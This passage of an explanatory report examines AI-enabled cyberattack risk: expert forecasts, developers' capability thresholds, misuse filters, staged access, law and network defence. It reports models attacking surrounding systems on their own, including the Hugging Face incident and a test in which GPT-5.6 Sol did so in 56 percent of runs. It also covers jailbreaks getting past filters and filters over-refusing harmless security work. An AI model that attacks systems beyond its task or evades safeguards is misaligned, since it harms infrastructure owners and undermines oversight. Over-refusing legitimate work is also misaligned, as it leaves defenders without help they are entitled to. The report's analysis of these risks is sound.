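| Amodei | A misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | No figure |
| AI insiders | A major event, most likely a cyberattack | April to October 2027 | They believe it will happen |
| Stuhlmüller | AI-based attacks on power, finance, the internet or water | October 2027 | "Plausible" |
| Bridgewater | An attack that damages the economy | November 2027 | One in three |

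Only Bridgewater gives a number, and its meaning depends on how large an attack has to be to count. On Johansmeyer's list of past losses, seven cyber catastrophes each cost more than $800 million in the 16 years from 2009 to 2024. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year is 35 percent, so a one-in-three forecast would be in line with the past. Only NotPetya cost more than $8 billion in that period, which implies a chance of about 6 percent a year. If Bridgewater means an attack of at least that size, its estimate is more than five times the chance implied by past losses.

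### Many sceptics are worried too

Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, thinks the situation is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times article. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, another account of the same article, describes him as one of many specialists who say that the theoretical catastrophes AI leaders discuss distract from attacks already under way.

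Lee nevertheless agrees with Amodei that people will die. He expects human attackers to cause the deaths by using AI against operational technology. He points out that Russian groups have collected years of knowledge from their attacks on Ukraine's grid and could now feed it into a model to plan larger ones. He also cites a 2017 attack on the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which might have caused a major accident if the malware had not unexpectedly shut the plant down.

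A more recent case fits his argument. In January 2026, attackers broke into the office network of a Mexican water utility and used Claude to explore it. Claude found a device connected to the water control system, behind a login page that required only a password, and identified it as a possible way in, according to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*, a Japanese report on a briefing by Lee.

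The security company Orange Cyberdefense recorded about 1,500 cases of criminals extorting money through cyberattacks in 2020, 7,100 in 2025, and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Charl van der Walt, who leads its research, says that some of these attacks didn't involve AI and that none was fully automated and run by AI.

From 2020 to 2025, the count grew by an average of 36 percent a year. At the current pace, 2026 will end with about 10,000 cases, 41 percent more than 2025. Growth has therefore sped up only slightly, although AI models have improved enormously. Most of the earlier growth came from an increase in the number of active criminal groups, from 33 to 114, while the number of cases per group rose by a little over a third. If AI had already allowed each group to handle many more victims by the end of 2025, cases per group would probably have risen faster.

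These figures are good evidence that autonomous AI does not currently dominate cybercrime. They are little help in estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe, because one event like NotPetya would barely change a count of thousands of extortion cases.

### What could a swarm of agents do?

Some of the criticism of Amodei concerns the words "the entire internet". Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considers such a takeover nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, thinks swarms could do many billions of dollars of damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports both views, which are compatible because Dhamani is talking about a total takeover and Madduluri about a large loss.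 Greg Notch of Expel, a third security company, contradicts Madduluri. He calls the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complains that people can make up any such story if they don't have to show how it would happen.

Past events suggest that a large loss would not require a total takeover. NotPetya cost about $10 billion and reached about 200,000 computers, or $50,000 per computer. At that rate, $200 billion of damage would take four million computers. The CrowdStrike outage cost large American companies about $600 for each of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, so the same damage would take 340 million machines. Both comparisons are rough because the damage depends on whose computers fail and whether the owners can restore them.

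Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute (not the Lee who runs Dragos) makes a stronger objection. An ordinary botnet costs little to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power, a dependence he calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that runs a commercial model can monitor the agents and cut them off, and attackers who use open-weight models still have to pay for computing.

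The need for computing power restrains large attacks more than small ones. A takeover of the AI Security Institute's hardened test network by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168. At that price, attacking a million networks would cost $168 million, which only a government or a very rich gang could pay, while attacking a thousand would cost $168,000. Criminals who run models on stolen cloud accounts have already run up larger bills. This restraint also works only if somebody is monitoring how the models are used, and OpenAI took days to discover that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

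Critics also point out that the agents in that attack had their safety filters switched off for a test. This matters a great deal for the risk of customers misusing a released model, but less for the accident Amodei describes, which could start inside a company running such a test.

Test results since 2025 have removed one reason for calm. In Transformer's 2025 article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, the security writer Bruce Schneier said he wasn't worried and that telling an AI to break into a network gave results that "aren't great". GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded in all 12 attempts on the test network. In the same article, GovAI researcher John Halstead said that a major attack on infrastructure requires an AI to use many different skills autonomously in unfamiliar systems. He said an AI able to break into the most secure systems would be "very close to AGI", meaning AI with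 human-level ability in all areas. His argument has held up better, because no test has yet shown a model coordinating attacks on many defended organisations. GovAI identified that coordination in 2026 as the main obstacle to blacking out a large region.

### Who would use it?

Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has the most developed explanation of why cyberattacks have caused so much harm but no catastrophe. In *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, a Blavatnik School of Government paper, he attributes this to three conditions. People rarely leave human safety entirely to computers. Only a few countries have the most destructive tools, and they weigh the consequences before using them. Defenders can also use the same technology as attackers.

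The second condition best explains why nobody has deliberately caused a catastrophe. Operations like the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme around 2010 took years of preparation, skilled people and some luck, so most groups could not attempt them. China could attempt them, but American officials think it unlikely to attack US infrastructure outside a serious confrontation, most likely over Taiwan. The group Volt Typhoon has had access to American water, energy, transport and communications networks for more than five years, according to 72news.ru.

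Some of that restraint may have weakened. In the summer of 2026, Iranian hackers broke into water systems in several US states, and officials in one county advised people to boil their water. *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of an article in that magazine, describes an argument that centralised control of its networks makes China more confident that it could withstand retaliation. If so, China has less reason to hold back than Martin's account suggests.

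Most criminals have little reason to cause a catastrophe. Marcus Hutchins, who helped stop WannaCry, says that attackers won't pay to develop new exploits if they can get in free by phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords). He thinks governments are different, because much of their work is building tools for the future, and outsiders see only the tools that governments use. A lack of advanced attacks is therefore better evidence about criminals than about governments.

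Martin himself considers this second condition the most fragile, because AI makes powerful attacks cheaper and easier. He worries most about nihilistic terrorist groups, which have long wanted the means to carry out such attacks and would not share a government's caution.

Accidents can happen despite caution or a lack of skill. Amodei's swarm scenario does not require a human enemy, so an argument about what attackers want does not answer him. In November 2026, Martin described his reasonable worst case as an accidental, out-of-control attack in which AI plays a part, like a much more powerful WannaCry or NotPetya. Ambulances would have to turn back and shops would be unable to take payments. He doubts that such an attack would be fully automated, and he and Amodei still disagree about how much the agents would do by themselves, but both now fear an attack that goes further than anyone intended.

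### How soon could defenders catch up?

Schneier, like many specialists, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. He was thinking about roughly the next ten years, and called the period before defenders gain that advantage "kind of scary". Amodei was writing about the next 6 to 12 months, so both could be right.

In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes that AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while companies that run critical infrastructure take months to discover an intrusion and recover. He also expects suppliers to stop supporting many older products because they can't afford to fix everything. Flaws in those products would then stay unfixed, however good the defensive models became.

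Lee, of Dragos, thinks defenders can win but expects that they won't. Someone who hears only that they can win might take him for an optimist.

### Do failed warnings count against new ones?

People have long predicted a cyber catastrophe. In 2010, The Economist illustrated an article on cyberwar with a skyline under a September 11-style attack. Leon Panetta, as US defense secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", but neither disaster happened.

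That record should make people somewhat more sceptical. Suppose someone in 2010 thought the yearly chance of a catastrophe was equally likely to be 5 percent or 0.5 percent. Sixteen years without one would be about twice as likely if the lower figure were right (0.995^16 ≈ 92 percent, against 0.95^16 ≈ 44 percent). That person should now give the higher figure about a one-in-three chance of being right.

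This change is modest and concerns the conditions of those 16 years. Whether it applies to the next few years depends on why the warnings did not come true. If attackers lacked the skill, the record becomes a much weaker guide once a model can supply it. Lee adds that from the 1980s until about 2021, attackers had to design each destructive attack from scratch because infrastructure differed so much between countries and industries. A substation in Washington, for example, had different equipment and communications from one in Tokyo. He thinks this has changed.

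If the catastrophes that people warned of didn't happen because people kept manual control of dangerous systems, the past record is a better guide to future risk. Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, and every plane in the air still landed safely. AI weakens the protection of manual control only if people choose to give it up.

But manual control protects airline passengers better than it protects people without electricity, so an attacker could cause deaths without crashing a plane. Switzerland's civil protection office estimates that a blackout of up to four days would kill about 320 people there through road accidents, candle fires and the failure of home ventilators, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Cyberangriffe auf Schweizer Infrastruktur*.

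A predicted catastrophe may also not happen because people acted on the warning. Lee says American rules have forced power companies to protect their control systems and have raised the general standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that AI's risks depend on what developers and governments do, so they aren't like dice with fixed odds. Two experts can therefore give different probabilities because one assumes companies will add safeguards and the other describes what would happen if they didn't.

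If no disaster has happened by the end of 2027, that will count heavily against the insiders who told Axios they expected one, but less against Bridgewater, which gave a two-in-three chance that nothing would happen. Amodei's claim is harder to check because he wrote about what a swarm could do, and a swarm might have that ability without ever escaping.

### Who gains from which forecast?

Amodei runs Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published his warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that he was not worried enough to delay the sale. According to Ya Libnan, AI companies also want to shape the laws that would follow a first disaster.

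Security companies also benefit when customers worry about the pumps and turbines they already own. Dragos sells protection for industrial systems, and Siemens Energy sells both equipment and security services to the energy industry. Critics can have a stake too. Karpf, who has spent years criticising technology executives' manifestos, wants the government to regulate AI companies more strictly, and his case is easier to make if people distrust the industry's own plans. Governments that want to win the AI race have a reason to play down the danger. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

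These motives are a reason to check what people say, but they don't make it false. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Van der Walt works for a company that could profit from fear of autonomous attacks, yet he reports finding no such attacks. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe. Bridgewater loses money if it misjudges the risk, so it has reason to be careful, but a fund can sensibly protect itself against an event it considers unlikely.

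### What does the alarm cost?

Fear of attacks has already caused some disruption. According to Adevărul, US officials linked hurried software updates to recent outages at Microsoft, in American air traffic and on an internal National Security Agency network.

Lee's complaint about distraction applies more to legislators and AI companies than to a water company. A water company that disconnects its controllers from the internet is better protected against criminals, foreign governments and runaway agents, so it doesn't have to decide which to fear most. Legislators and AI companies do have to choose, because a law about testing advanced models would not pay for a second IT worker at the water company, and hiring that worker would not prevent an accident in an AI laboratory.

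Households face the same choice on a smaller scale. Stuhlmüller recommends keeping several weeks' cash, 14 gallons of water per person, two weeks' food, and a battery and solar panel that cost about $1,250. A larger system with a generator costs about $5,000. According to Adevărul's *Cum se pregătește o expertă în securitate cibernetică pentru o apocalipsă digitală*, the security writer Nicole Perlroth suggests keeping a few days' supplies, much as for an earthquake or a hurricane. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *when is it worth personally preparing for ai disasters* recommends spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation, then going back to preventing the disasters.

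Water and tinned food are cheap and useful in any emergency, so a household can buy them without settling the argument about AI. But for someone who puts the chance of a long blackout in the coming year at 10 percent, the $1,250 battery set is worth buying only if having power during that blackout would be worth at least $12,500. At 0.1 percent, it would have to be worth $1.25 million. The real thresholds are lower because the equipment lasts for years and also works after a storm, but the decision still depends a good deal on which experts are right.

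## What guardrails do AI developers put on their models?

AI developers also have to decide how much protection to build before anyone knows which experts are right. The largest companies try to decide part of this in advance by setting *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they have committed to add safeguards or hold a model back.

### From a threat scenario to a decision

A company begins by imagining how somebody could do great harm with its model. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends starting with the worst outcomes and looking at precedents such as NotPetya and the Morris worm. The company then describes the attackers, the flaws they would exploit, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and looks for the stages where attackers would get stuck without AI. Its tests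 should measure whether the model gets them past those stages.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has a cyber example that shows the whole sequence:

1. **Threat scenario:** an AI carries out damaging attacks by itself, for no more than human experts would cost.
2. **Test:** the model attempts hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.
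3. **Threshold:** it solves half of them.
4. **Safeguards:** the company protects the model against theft before developing it this far, and checks the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities.
5. **Decision:** the company goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could solve every task of eight hours or more in the AI Security Institute's test. Models can go from far below a capability threshold to beyond it within a year, so companies need some warning before a model reaches one. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give a warning while a model is still approaching the actual threshold.

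### Three companies' cyber thresholds

The table is based on OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), an earlier OpenAI summary of its levels, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Company and level | Definition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" (the general definition for all fields) | Safeguards before release |
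| OpenAI, Critical | The model develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for a wide range of well-protected critical systems with nobody guiding it, or devises and executes "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a high-level goal | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | The model "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Stronger protection against theft, and a written safety case before outside release |
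| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in this policy | A separate legal framework covers cyber offence |

OpenAI defines its Critical level by what a model can do, so testers can check it fairly directly by seeing whether the model writes a working exploit. Google DeepMind defines its level by added harm, which is closer to what people care about, but testers can't measure that by testing the model alone.

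Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, perhaps because it uses the term "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. Anthropic instead assesses cyber offence in tiers under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes to comply with California's SB 53.

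### OpenAI slows down Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. Its models' score on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High, and on August 7 it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical.

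A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the company. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model, and monitoring of its written reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until suitable safeguards were in place.

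OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. The company linked that pause to its models' attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra took no part, so not every delay that month was due to the threshold. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28.

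OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that label. Experts had watched it break out of a well-protected browser and, separately, take full control of a well-protected operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its new safeguards were good enough to release the model safely, a conclusion it had reached 25 days after first suspecting that Astra was Critical.

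OpenAI had to work out much of its response in those weeks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 rules, had criticised OpenAI for not yet deciding how to respond to Critical models. By August 18 the company was rewriting the rules again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The threshold made OpenAI stop some work at considerable cost. This is good evidence that a written commitment can affect a company's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the release was safe, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient.

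On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This later decision depended more on the researchers' concerns than on a threshold.

### Who gets a model first?

A company can give a model it considers too dangerous for everyone to a smaller group of users, a practice called *staged access*. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it through Project Glasswing to selected organisations that defend widely used software. In June, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners. With Astra, OpenAI opened advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

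Defenders chosen for early access get time to search their own products for flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. If those products are widely used, the fixes also make many other people safer once they install them. Mozilla made 423 fixes to Firefox in one month, which shows how much a well-staffed developer can do with AI.

European banks and their supervisors complained, reasonably, that they had not been given access. Banks use much of the same software as the companies that got access, but they also run programs they wrote themselves and connect common products in their own ways, and a browser company will not check those for them. Supervisors without access have to rely on other people's reports to judge how serious the danger is.

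Wider access would have helped them, but each additional partner adds accounts that somebody could steal or misuse. A developer could reduce this conflict by choosing partners by how many others depend on them. That would favour makers of shared software and operators of payment systems over large companies that mostly protect themselves. It would still do little for a small water company, which may not have anyone who could use the model.

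### What do misuse filters block?

A *misuse filter* is a separate AI system that checks users' requests to a model and its answers, and blocks requests that look dangerous. Filters matter most once the public can use a model, as with Claude Fable 5, which SC Media described as a Mythos-level model. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups.

| Type of request | Examples | What the filter should do |
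|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, security checks of industrial controllers or payment systems | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow much of it, but still block a large fraction |
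| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, investigating an intrusion | Allow it, apart from occasional errors |

An attacker and an honest tester may ask for exactly the same thing, so Anthropic uses a "safety margin" in which the filter also blocks requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, according to its announcement on redeploying the model.

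A made-up example shows how a larger margin can mean refusing many more honest requests. Suppose that attackers send 100 of every 100,000 security requests. One filter blocks 90 of those and 2 percent of the honest requests, or about 2,000. A stricter filter blocks 99 of the attackers' requests and 10 percent of the honest ones, or about 10,000. It therefore stops nine more of the attackers' requests but refuses about 8,000 more honest ones. That could be worthwhile if one of the nine would have led to a catastrophe, but the security workers whose requests were refused wouldn't see that the filter had prevented it.

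Security researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, soon reported that Fable 5 refused harmless work, and Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal. The most problematic refusals involve industrial controllers and payment systems. Anthropic has good reason to be careful with these systems because a failure could do enormous damage, but the block also stops their owners from testing them with the public model.

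Filters also miss some harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, people used *jailbreaks*, unusual prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards, to ask for forbidden cyber help. Not counting any separate filter, Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts aren't independent and other safeguards would catch some of them. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks calls these protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" and expects the most determined attackers to get past them.

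Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It considers how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. It would score zero today, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

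### Knowing the user and guarding the model

If a filter can't tell from a request whether it comes from a security tester or a criminal, the company can try to find out who is asking. Identity checks make it harder for anonymous attackers to use a model's most dangerous abilities, and let the company relax its filters for people it trusts. In 2024, Anthropic proposed judging applicants by their trustworthiness and by how beneficial their intended use is (Anthropic, 2026). A security firm with a legal department can supply evidence of both fairly easily, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may find it harder. Verification also can't help much if someone steals an approved user's account.

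AI developers watch what accounts do over time. A person who tries ten jailbreaks in a row looks more suspicious than someone who makes one odd request, and an attack split into harmless-looking pieces may be visible only across several conversations. OpenAI refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers risky.

This monitoring requires companies to keep records. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days in almost all cases, logs every time an employee looks at them, and does not train models on them. Even with these limits, storing the records may be unacceptable to a security firm whose clients don't want descriptions of their unfixed flaws on anyone else's computers.

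Monitoring can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warns that its checks may stop long tasks by mistake, including tasks that seem unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. That would be a serious problem for a hospital using an AI agent to contain an intrusion at night.

All these measures depend on the company keeping control of the *model weights*, the numbers that determine how a model works. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filter, identity check or monitoring, and could remove the refusals the company trained into it.

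Google DeepMind recommends security designed to stop well-resourced criminals and dishonest insiders from stealing a model with strong hacking abilities. It acknowledges that states might also want to steal such a model, but argues that defenders could adapt after a theft and that stricter security would slow innovation too much. The argument that defenders could adapt is weakest for power plants and other sites that install updates slowly.

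Anthropic has gone further in some respects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is encouraging, but the number of fixes also shows how many weaknesses a leading AI company can have. Strict protection also hinders some defenders, because a bank or utility that can't send its code to an outside company can't run the model on its own machines either.

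Besides misuse, developers have to consider that a model might attack systems on its own. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models impossible or very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI still monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, and estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output.

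### Anthropic pauses its releases

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the delays costly. The company had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier.

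Amodei also announced two separate measures. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to develop later models. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

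The release pause directly addresses misuse by customers. It does less to prevent accidents during testing, because Anthropic can keep developing and using models internally, though it also delayed the full internal deployment of one model. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold that could have triggered the pause, so executives can pause and resume releases at their own discretion. Outsiders have no agreed test for whether the filters have improved enough.

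### What does the law require?

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic, which supported the law, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

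SB 53 holds companies to frameworks they write themselves and does not set a level of hacking ability at which they must stop. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size would hardly matter to Anthropic, which raised $81 billion by selling shares in November, though the publicity might. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out cyberattacks in which people closely direct the AI.

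The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers those attacks. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's template follows the code in always including cyber offence among the risks to assess, and defines it to include making large attacks easier for people as well as making them more damaging. Under the code, a company has to:

- define levels of risk, including at least one beyond its current models, and the safeguards for each;
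- estimate when its models will reach the higher levels;
- assess a model before putting it on the market, and reassess its most capable ones at least every six months, with some exceptions;
- report serious incidents.

The code also requires strong protection against model theft, but exempts models less capable than one anyone can already download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. Companies still choose their own cyber thresholds, as they do in California.

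### How much do the companies promise?

Both sets of rules rely on company frameworks, so the commitments in those frameworks matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

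Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54 percent, so most could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practices of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
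| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Oversight within the company | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on searching for previously unidentified risks, which matters most for black swans. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Many wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, which does not commit them to taking those steps.

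These scores measure companies' written promises rather than what they do, and some of the scoring is a matter of judgement. The researchers did the study at SaferAI, and three of them also helped write the standard behind the criteria. The results are already dated, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April version, considers it an improvement but finds that it relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

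Developers' promises and behaviour need separate scores. In 2026, Anthropic paused its releases even though it had not promised to do so at any particular level of hacking ability. A company could also have an excellent framework and ignore it.

### What happens when other models catch up?

Safeguards on one company's model do little once attackers can download an equally capable one, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Holding a model back for those months helps only where defenders use the time to find flaws and install fixes.

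Delays also shrink a company's lead. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it if the Chinese companies don't slow down too. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a delay can erase most of one company's lead over the others.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, partly because of competition between developers. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It now argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, so it cannot commit alone to everything it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind also allows itself to consider whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards.

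Both positions make sense for a single company. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another prevents little additional harm. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company reasons this way, each weakly safeguarded release helps justify the next, and total risk can keep rising even though no single release adds much. A rule that applied to all developers would avoid this, but neither SB 53 nor the EU code sets a common cyber threshold.

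Thresholds based on ability also don't account for who can use a model or how well its potential targets are defended, a weakness SaferAI tried to address with its risk models. The same model is far more dangerous as a free download than in the hands of 20 vetted partners, but its test scores are identical. The risk can also change while the model stays the same, falling when companies install patches and rising when thousands of them move to a supplier with weak security. A developer that tests only before release will miss those changes.

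## How can an organisation limit the damage?

A bank or a power company can influence how far an intruder gets and how soon its service returns, though it has no say in which AI models attackers use or how well the developers guard them. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter from the European Central Bank (ECB) to the large banks it supervises, advises them to assume that attackers will get through their outer defences. The same assumption makes sense for a hospital or a water company.

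### What is there, and who can reach it?

An operator first needs a list of its computers, programs and suppliers that shows which services stop when each one fails. Without it, staff spend the first days of an emergency looking for the affected equipment. In October 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that a foreign state's hackers had accessed the source code of F5, whose devices manage traffic on many large networks. According to CBS News' *Cybersecurity order warns of "imminent risk" to federal agencies following possible breach*, CISA gave federal agencies a week to install F5's updates and another week to report which devices they had. CISA knew that federal networks contained thousands of these devices, but did not expect a clearer count of those reachable from the public internet until the end of the month. An agency with an up-to-date list could have started patching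 on the first day.

Even a perfect list is of limited use if suppliers don't tell customers when something is wrong. F5 discovered the intrusion on August 9 but didn't announce it until more than two months later, partly because the US Justice Department had decided a delay was justified. Lists also tend to miss equipment that contractors bring in, like the Danfoss controllers in French supermarkets.

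The operator can then disconnect everything that doesn't need to be on the internet, which reduces the number of people who can try to break in. The supermarket attack is good evidence for this, because the attackers could reach only the controllers that somebody had left open to the internet. Disconnecting equipment is also cheap, but it doesn't stop an intruder who gets in through an employee's laptop or a supplier's update. Engineers who want to repair a machine from home will also be tempted to reconnect it.

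### Dividing the network

*Segmentation* means dividing a network into sections and controlling what can pass between them, so that an intruder in one section can't easily reach the rest. Suppose a company has 5,000 servers. On an undivided network, an intruder may be able to reach all of them. If the company divides them into 20 sections of 250, and an intruder in one section has a 10 percent chance of crossing into each of the others, the average loss is

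250 + (19 × 0.1 × 250) = 725 servers

The benefit disappears if administrators use the same password in every section, because an intruder who steals it, as NotPetya stole passwords, can reach all 5,000 again.

Segmenting a network may only delay a capable AI agent. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's hardened test network even though the network was divided into three sections. But the takeover typically took 15 hours, which would have given a security team time to notice.

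Dividing the network helps most with equipment that nobody can patch. An old pump controller still has its flaws, but far fewer computers can send it commands. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, recommends this for products that suppliers no longer support, along with firewalls and letting machines run only approved programs.

### Restricting privileges

*Least privilege* means giving each person and program only the permissions they need. The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how much damage attackers can do with a permission that is too broad. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) describes the attack, based on Binance's own report:

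1. In June, an engineer who was looking for an AI coding tool installed software that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold and move customers' money.
2. In September, a second engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded a programming test that contained hidden malware.
3. On October 20, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One of them held a *token*, a stored digital key, that let its holder install software on Binance's servers.
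4. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to install a program of their own, and then used Binance's internal service for approving transfers to send money to themselves.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' secret keys. The attackers didn't need the keys because they could use the service that did the signing. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

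The security executive Ori Segal lists reused credentials and overly broad permissions among the parts of the attack that required no AI, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance internal AI was used in hack*. If the token had expired after an hour, or if new software on those servers had needed a second person's approval, the attackers would have needed another way in. They were patient, so they might have found one. Strict permissions also slow down legitimate work, so engineers tend to keep long-lasting tokens on their computers.

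### How fast should an operator patch?

Delaying a software update leaves known flaws open, but rushing it can take the service down. AI has made this choice harder by finding so many flaws.

In November 2026, outages hit well-known American organisations within six days, and several US officials blamed hurried patches. Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, reports that Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, thought hurried patches were a more likely cause than a cyberattack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' patching was causing some short-term disruption. The causes reported at the time, mostly in Protos' *LIVE* (2026), only weakly support the officials' explanation.

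| Organisation | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
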